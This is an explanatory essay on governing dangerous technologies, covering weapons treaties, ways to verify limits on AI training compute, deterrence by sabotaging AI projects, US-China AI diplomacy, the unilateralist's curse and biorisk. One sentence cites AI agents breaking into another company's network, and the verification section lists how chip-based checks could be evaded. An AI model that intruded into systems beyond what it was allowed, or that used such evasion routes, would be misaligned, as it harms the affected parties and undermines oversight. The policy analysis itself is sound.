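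Suppose ten states would each build 100 missiles without a treaty. A treaty that limits each state to 95 prevents 50 missiles if all ten comply. A treaty that limits each to 50 prevents 450 if nine comply and the tenth still builds 100, so it prevents nine times as many missiles despite worse compliance.

Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. A shallow treaty can still be useful, for example by stopping a later government from reversing the policy. But the objection means counting violations is a poor way to judge treaties on dangerous technologies.

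### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Three treaties cover the most destructive of these technologies.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force since** | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| **What it bans** | New nuclear-armed states among its members | Developing, making and holding biological weapons | Developing, making, holding and using chemical weapons |
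| **How members check** | International inspections of nuclear material | No inspections; members can complain to the UN Security Council | International inspections of military and industrial sites |
| **Main known cheats** | Iraq, North Korea, Libya | Soviet Union | Syria |
| **How the cheating came out** | War, inspectors' samples, intelligence | Defectors, a fatal leak, Russian admissions | Attacks on civilians and later investigations |

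The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to enrich uranium and run reactors as long as inspectors can check that members are not diverting material to weapons. Nuclear plants are expensive and mostly separate from other industries, so inspectors learn little about a country's other military forces. Vaynman and Volpe report that in 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But the officials also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

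Inspections have often detected problems without solving them. In 1992, samples showed that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, but it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq's earlier programme escaped detection because inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared. The programme's discovery after the 1991 Gulf War led to a stronger inspection agreement, which is voluntary.

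Iran shows how the trade-off can damage an existing inspection system. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers, which it denied, and Iran suspended cooperation. Whether or not the accusation was true, a state that expects an attack has less reason to admit inspectors.

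The Non-Proliferation Treaty remained in force in 2026. At a summit in November, Xi Jinping called on states to adhere to it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme's existence in 1992.

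Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a similar programme until he toured American sites in 1991. If other Soviet officials shared that belief, earlier visits might have weakened their case for cheating. The convention also fits the objection raised by Downs and his colleagues, because it required little of the United States, which had already given up biological weapons in 1969, and a great deal of the Soviet Union.

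In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would probably miss violations but might expose secrets from companies and biodefense research. The convention still has no inspectorate in 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger record. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Chemical plants are common in civilian industry, but inspectors can check production records and take samples. Companies helped design rules that protect their trade secrets. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site, though the host may cover sensitive equipment. By 2025 no member had demanded one, even when it suspected a violation.

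Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American attack and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Destroying this declared stockpile did not stop the government from hiding or making more. International investigators later found that the Syrian air force had continued to use chemical weapons, and in 2021 other members suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help inspectors find what remained. Several Western governments also accuse Russia of using nerve agents against opponents at home and abroad, which it denies. The treaty remains in force in 2026.

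### US and Russian weapons after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, ended on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), on-site inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

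The Kremlin said in February that both sides saw the need for talks. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that in August a source told a Russian newspaper that no dialogue was taking place.

Problems with verification do not explain this failure very well. Long-range missiles are among the easiest weapons to limit by Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, and the two countries had inspected each other's forces for years. The dispute is largely about terms. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts limits. An equal limit could let China build up, while a limit at current levels would make its disadvantage permanent.

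Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November and discussed nuclear weapons. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no limits, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Checking limits on AI

AI as a whole belongs in the most difficult of Vaynman and Volpe's groups. The same model can help a company find flaws in its own software or help an army attack someone else's. Banks, hospitals and armed forces may also use the same data centre, so an inspector there could learn many unrelated secrets. Compliance with a treaty banning "military AI" would therefore be very hard to check.

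A narrower treaty might be practical, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty controls nuclear material rather than all physics research. Most verification proposals concentrate on computing power, because the largest training runs need scarce chips and are hard to hide. Governments would register advanced chips and inspect data centres to check that the chips were there. Inspectors would then look for evidence of how the chips had been used.

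In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this. Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would check that record against the fingerprints and repeat parts of the run on a computer both sides trusted. The fingerprints don't reveal the model itself, so the method resembles the missile sensor of 1987.

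Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a state used 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the state used only 100, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, but a run on so few chips would take much longer.

These checks would miss smuggled or secretly made chips. They could also miss training spread across many small sites, or improvements to a model that need little computing power. A stolen model would need no large training run. Better methods would also gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay within the limit and train a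 model that would originally have needed eight times the permitted computing power.

Counting chips also can't show whether the resulting models are dangerous, only how much computing a state is doing. An agreement would need regular revisions and perhaps tests of the finished models, but those tests would reveal more secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest an independent body that reports only whether a state is complying, as an inspector could for AI companies, but each state might suspect the body of spying for the other.

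These methods have not yet been tested in a treaty on AI. They could make large violations much harder to hide, which may be enough if a dangerous model needs a very large training run, but they offer little protection if a small group can build one cheaply.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals, who would expect to be dominated if it succeeded or to face catastrophe if it lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. A state that expected sabotage would not try to race ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors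 call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think something like it already exists.

This kind of deterrence does not require the two sides to trust each other, but it works only if a state can recognise a dangerous project in time. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress has no obvious point at which sabotage becomes justified. Critics including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, and the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warn that sabotage could lead to a wider war.

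Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly. If each successful attack delayed a developer by two months, a rival would need six successful attacks a year to stop the project completely. The developer would also have a strong reason to spread out and hide its computers, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to accept some vulnerability by building data centres away from cities and making clear which projects would provoke a response. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. But they already knew what a nuclear war would do to them, whereas governments do not agree about the danger of advanced AI. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a good agreement would spare both sides damaging outcomes such as a preventive attack. The threat of sabotage may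 be more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a permanent substitute for an agreement.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI has so far produced ways to communicate but no limits on development. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms both steps but calls the technology AI.

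A direct communication channel between rival states could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. China might not believe the explanation, but offering none would be worse. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, which they left out because they could not agree on inspections.

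Neither government currently seems to want a slowdown. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi warned in June that people could lose control of the technology, and he said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. But Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert dominance (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). Amodei has given Beijing grounds for that suspicion by calling for democracies to keep as large a lead as possible.

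China is more willing than the United States to support international governance. In July, Xi called for a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026, quoting pool video). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management.

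Trump and Xi held a separate meeting that day for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips unresolved. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier, including on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). That commitment goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it may be shallow in Downs's sense, since neither leader is likely to want software to start a war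 without him. It would also be hard to verify, because a weapon can look the same from outside whether a person or a program makes the decision.

Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If both governments prefer a race to a joint slowdown, they are in the game called Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and better verification would not change their choice. They might still be wrong about their interests, and a serious accident or better evidence about the risk of losing control could persuade them that a race is worse for both.

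Some measures are possible in the meantime. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, suggests that the two countries share advice on computer security and cooperate against terrorist misuse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security whatever the other does. That could work for measures that are worth taking even if the other country does not, such as protecting powerful models from theft. But the approach gives neither country a reason to accept a delay that would let the other overtake it.

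## When a single actor can cause the harm

An agreement among the leading states or companies gives little protection if somebody outside it can cause the harm alone. That person may mean no harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, saying that a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of land. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of many well-meaning actors can do it alone.

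### One mistake is enough

Suppose that an act would make the world worse, with a true value of −1. Several actors each estimate its value and go ahead if their estimate is above zero. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only after overestimating the value by more than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that *N* actors all hold back is therefore about 0.84 to the power *N*. At least one goes ahead about 58 per cent of the time with five actors and about 97 per cent of the time with twenty.

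None of these actors is selfish or biased. Their errors average zero, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. The largest of five errors averages about 1.2 standard deviations, and the largest of twenty about 1.9. For the same reason, the winner of an auction often pays too much. A treaty with penalties would gain the actors nothing, because they already want the same thing.

The numbers depend on the actors' errors being independent. If all twenty relied on the same study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and if their errors were identical, the risk would stay at 16 per cent however many actors there were. Experts share much of their evidence, so the curse is probably weaker in practice than in the example.

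### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the curse. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is often the best first step, but people who have heard all the arguments may still disagree, and discussing a dangerous discovery can spread it. Szilard could not easily persuade other physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions without telling them why.

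An actor can also correct their own estimate without talking to anyone. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, but at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany would build one, and so helped to start the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Someone in his position can reason that their choice matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, and that the others' restraint would be evidence that they are too optimistic about acting.

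In one version of the model, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when they estimate the act's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. The chance that somebody carries out an act worth −1 then falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the chance that somebody carries out an act worth +1 falls only from almost 100 to 94 per cent. But to set this threshold, actors must know roughly how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make such calculations.

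The third way is for each actor to keep their own opinion but let the group decide. The actors can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree. Even letting only the tallest person decide would reduce the risk to 16 per cent. National laws can fail because one permissive country is enough to let the work go ahead, just as one optimistic scientist is.

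Voting also raises the question of who should vote. If only those able to carry out the act can vote, this excludes both the people who never acquired the ability because they thought it too dangerous and the millions who might suffer the consequences.

A veto removes the curse but creates the opposite error. When every actor must agree, the most pessimistic estimate decides.

| Number of actors | Anyone can act: chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Majority vote: chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Anyone can veto: chance that an act worth +1 fails |
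|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 58% |
| 20 | 97% | Below 0.01% | 97% |

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a veto, and some of their vetoes may reflect honest mistakes as well as national interests. A veto makes sense when wrongly going ahead would be far worse than wrongly holding back, as with releasing a virus that could start a pandemic. But giving twenty committees a veto over ordinary medical research would stop much useful work.

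### Is acting alone usually good?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. Many people who defied their contemporaries did much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that people in the past were so deferential that the curse may have brought independent action closer to the right level.

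*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that pressures to conform still exist. Dissenters lose friends, funding and promotions, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. The essay recommends arguing about the specific harm an action could do, because a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress everywhere. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational? (2017)* suggests that people may already conform by about the right amount without thinking about it.

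The essay's examples fit a narrower conclusion. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be false. He helped prevent an irreversible act, whereas the curse mainly concerns people who start one. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor, made his colleagues wash their hands, and they could have stopped if he had been wrong. A reader adds in a comment that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in the policy he exposed, so they were hardly neutral judges of the common good.

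Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but offers a more useful test by pointing out that institutions often catch an optimist's mistake later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because years of trials will follow. An inventor can pursue an idea that most people think worthless, because usually only the inventor and the investors lose if it fails. The curse matters most where no later check exists. Armstrong expects this where harms are rare but enormous, where a field is poorly regulated, and where a technology is new. Some pathogen research carries a risk of rare but enormous harm, and advanced AI may meet all three conditions.

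### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The curse can arise even when everyone means well. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis also covers people who want to cause destruction, and states whose leaders feel driven to risk it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Such a ball would be so dangerous because of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which combines weak policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

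| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | Much more severe global warming |
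| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom uses Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, to show that a careful calculation can miss something important. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

The Type 1 risk depends on how many people are able to cause the harm. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. If 1,000 people can make one, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.1 per cent. If a million people can, it is 63 per cent, and if ten million can, it is almost 100 per cent.

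Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would therefore cut the total risk from this type by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. If the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely, halving the number of people willing to attack would change the outcome in about one case in twenty.

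Bostrom sees two general remedies: preventive policing by states that could stop almost any forbidden act by a small group before it happened, and a global authority that could make states cooperate when competition between them was dangerous. A biological weapon that one person could make would require both, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

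Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a necklace with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Such a system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so he suggests that it may have to exist in advance, even if governments rarely use it. He does not recommend building it now. His claim that mass surveillance would be necessary applies only if a black-ball technology appears, a condition emphasised in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*.

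### The danger of the cure

A government with this power could make itself impossible to remove. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad world government might never let anyone try an alternative. He mentions safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, but leaves open whether they would work. The people who control the cameras could ignore those rules.

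Even an honest and fairly accurate system would accuse many innocent people. In a country of 100 million where one person in a million is planning mass destruction, a system that flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter, but this system would flag about a thousand.

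In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people whom surveillance is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. The possibility is a reason not to assume that more control always reduces risk, although a novel isn't evidence about terrorists.

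Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. A rough map could help funding agencies, though forecasters have trouble even with existing technologies. Malicious readers could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies.

### How likely is a black ball?

Bostrom's examples show that such a technology is conceivable, but not that one is likely. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes the opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays weak. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and takes the dangerous end seriously. Admiral William Leahy, who knew a good deal about explosives, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. He lacked the physics he needed to see that it would.

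The record of small groups is more reassuring. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with money and trained scientists, tried and failed to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons in the 1990s. The deadliest biological attack of recent decades by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, killed five people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

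The past may be a poor guide if the necessary skills become common. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that cheaper biotechnology could make the pool of potential attackers thousands or millions of times larger. Thorstad is sceptical of such warnings. Ord's argument needs evidence that people with rare destructive motives will acquire the skills, because a cheaper tool removes only one of the obstacles they face.

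### Defensive technology

Whether a danger can destroy a society depends partly on the society. As Nielsen notes, a molecule that could cause a pandemic in one population may do little harm in one that is immune. Governments can therefore reduce some risks without identifying who might cause them.

Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it to three others. If cleaner indoor air, masks and early testing prevent 60 per cent of those infections, each case still leads to 1.2 more and the outbreak grows. If they prevent 70 per cent, each case leads to 0.9 more and the outbreak dies out. These measures work whether the virus arose naturally, escaped from a laboratory or was released in an attack, and they don't require people to wear surveillance cameras.

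Bostrom calls the wider strategy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted a similar idea called "d/acc". Nielsen points out that neither explains how to make it profitable. Cleaner air in one company's offices also prevents infections elsewhere, so free riding is a problem here too. Nielsen suggests looking at taxes on the harm a technology does to others, including an "AI danger tax".

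Some weapons may always be easier to make than to defend against, and Bostrom thinks there may be no protection against nuclear explosions. But air filtration and disease monitoring look like a better first investment against pandemics than universal surveillance, because they would be useful even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were false.

### Bird flu and horsepox

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had each made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. In January 2012 leading flu researchers began a 60-day pause in such work, which eventually lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting then favoured full publication. After reading revised versions, the advisory board backed this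 too, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full later that year.

Experts shared their evidence and voted, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but a third of the board still objected to one paper. The larger weakness was that the discussion began only after the viruses existed. Armstrong says the researchers had relied on the usual safety checks, such as reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Nobody had designed those checks for an accident that could affect the whole world.

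The horsepox dispute is a closer example of the curse. In 2017 the public learned that a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA made to order. A drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine had helped pay for the work. Critics feared that publishing the method would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans replied that scientists already knew such work was possible.

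Two journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in 2018 after its committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Suppose the true value of publishing such a paper were −1, and three journals each estimated that value independently, with normally distributed errors that had a standard deviation of 1. If each journal published when its estimate was positive, at least one would accept the paper about 40 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that *PLOS ONE* was wrong, but two careful refusals could not keep the method private once another journal accepted the paper. A shared review body for the few papers of this kind would remove the problem among the journals that used it.

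### Pauses, screening and mirror life

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It could only ask privately funded researchers to pause. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of risky projects, but only a handful went through it. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

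The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind until then. He also asked for a plan to cover privately funded work. The deadline passed that September without a new policy. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. An unclear rule can therefore stop useful research while leaving privately funded research largely unaffected.

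Screening orders for synthetic DNA interferes much less with ordinary science. A 2024 federal framework would have required researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that check their customers and orders. In a 2025 executive order, Trump told officials to revise this framework too, within 90 days, and they also missed that deadline. Even the original version would not have applied to privately funded buyers. A law covering every seller in a country would close that gap there, but buyers could still order from sellers abroad.

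Screening software also has to keep improving. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs failed to recognise them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, which gave the makers time to fix most of the weakness. The researchers also left the most sensitive data with an independent body that gives access only to approved applicants. This is a practical answer to Szilard's problem, because the people who could repair the flaw learned of it first.

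Restraint is easiest before anyone has the dangerous ability. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for a halt to attempts to create mirror bacteria. These bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life, so immune systems might not recognise them and natural predators might not be able to digest them. Some of the signatories had themselves worked towards creating mirror cells. The group thought creating one was probably at least a decade away, and it did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

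Few laboratories could try to build a mirror cell soon, and no industry depends on one, so the halt disrupts little. But it is voluntary, and a single laboratory could ignore it. If the tools become much cheaper, funding agencies and governments will need binding rules before many laboratories can try.

### Is AI spreading dangerous ability?

AI could enable more people to cause such harm by teaching them skills that now take years to learn. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* notes that a 2023 US presidential order singled out biological threats for testing and set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that warnings of catastrophic attacks rest on limited evidence.

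The most direct test so far is a randomised trial published by the research group Active Site in February 2026. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stood in for the stages of work on viruses. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the main tasks, compared with five in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but each difference could have been due to chance. The pooled estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

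This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people succeeded in either group. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have missed it. Detecting a doubling reliably would have required more than 300 people in each group. Newer models may help more, and the trial did not cover people who already had scientific training.

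A trial like this also measures only part of the risk. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that policymakers need to turn tests of AI models into estimates of actual harm. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack is about 0.1 per cent. If AI tripled both the chance of success and the number of people who try, the risk would rise ninefold. The trial could not detect the increase in attempts, because the researchers recruited the participants.

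In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a difficult written test, and fell to 0.4 per cent if governments also required DNA screening and companies kept their models closed and well protected. These figures are informed guesses, and the trial shows that a written test can overstate what people achieve in a laboratory. But the experts thought that policy could offset most of the added risk.

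Keeping the best models closed may only delay public access to their capabilities. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the leading downloadable ones, had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates are for general ability, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

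People can remove many of the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Developers can make dangerous biological knowledge harder to restore by leaving it out of the training data, though a user can still give the model documents to read. A downloaded model can't supply DNA, so a DNA seller that checks its orders can still stop a customer whom no AI company can monitor.

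## How errors of judgement and conflicts of interest combine

Errors of judgement can lead to the unilateralist's curse even when everyone shares the same goals, and a prisoner's dilemma can arise even when no one makes a mistake. Most decisions about dangerous technologies involve both errors and conflicting interests, and their combined effect isn't simply the sum of the two. A small chance of error can wreck an agreement that everyone wants, but some errors lead people to cooperate when accurate reasoners would not.

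### Small doubts and many actors

In the two-player stag hunt described earlier, each side gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race. If only one paces, it gets 0 and its rival gets 2. A company should therefore pace only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pace too.

Suppose there are six companies, and pacing benefits a company only if all the others pace too. Each company still needs a better than 50 per cent chance that all five others will pace. If those five decide independently, each must be about 87 per cent likely to pace, because 0.87 to the power 5 is about 0.5.

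All six companies might prefer mutual pacing, while everyone knows that each has a 15 per cent chance of misjudging the danger and racing regardless. The chance that a company's five rivals all pace would then be at most 44 per cent, so every company would race. A single company that controlled the whole technology and had the same chance of error would race only 15 per cent of the time.

An agreement that can survive one breach is much easier to sustain. If pacing were still worthwhile when four of the other five companies paced, each company would need to be only about 69 per cent reliable. Shared evidence also helps, because a company that has recognised the danger can expect others who saw the same evidence to recognise it too. But if a company that paced alone lost 2 instead of getting nothing, the required reliability would rise to 75 per cent with two companies and 94 per cent with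 six.

### The spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described what he called the spiral model, in which two states that want only security become enemies. One strengthens its defences, and the other arms as well because it can't be sure the new weapons are defensive. The first state knows it means no harm and assumes its rival knows this too, so it sees the rival's response as aggression and arms further.

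Suppose state A is 80 per cent confident that state B wants to pace, and then B buys a large number of AI chips. If B would buy them as insurance 60 per cent of the time when it wanted to pace, and would buy them 90 per cent of the time when it wanted to race, A should still be 73 per cent confident that B wants to pace. But A may think that if B wanted to pace, it would have nothing to fear and would buy the chips only 10 per cent of the time. A's confidence then falls to 31 per cent, which is too low for pacing to be worthwhile in the two-player stag hunt. A therefore races, which gives B a real reason to race as well.

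Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and sees concessions as a sign of weakness. Reassurance can end a spiral, but it may encourage an aggressor. A hostile exchange looks much the same in both cases, so leaders can easily choose the wrong remedy.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and soon afterwards launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the numbers of Soviet launchers that American intelligence predicted in an estimate approved in February 1960 with the actual numbers.

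| Middle of | Actual number | Main estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in a February 1959 speech that his country was mass-producing long-range missiles, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. A year after the speech, analysts had still not identified a single launch site. They reasonably expected the Soviet Union to deploy many missiles because it was still testing its first long-range missile, but they didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few.

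High estimates of Soviet missile numbers also suited the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, and John F. Kennedy, who made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Kennedy expanded American missile programmes soon after taking office.

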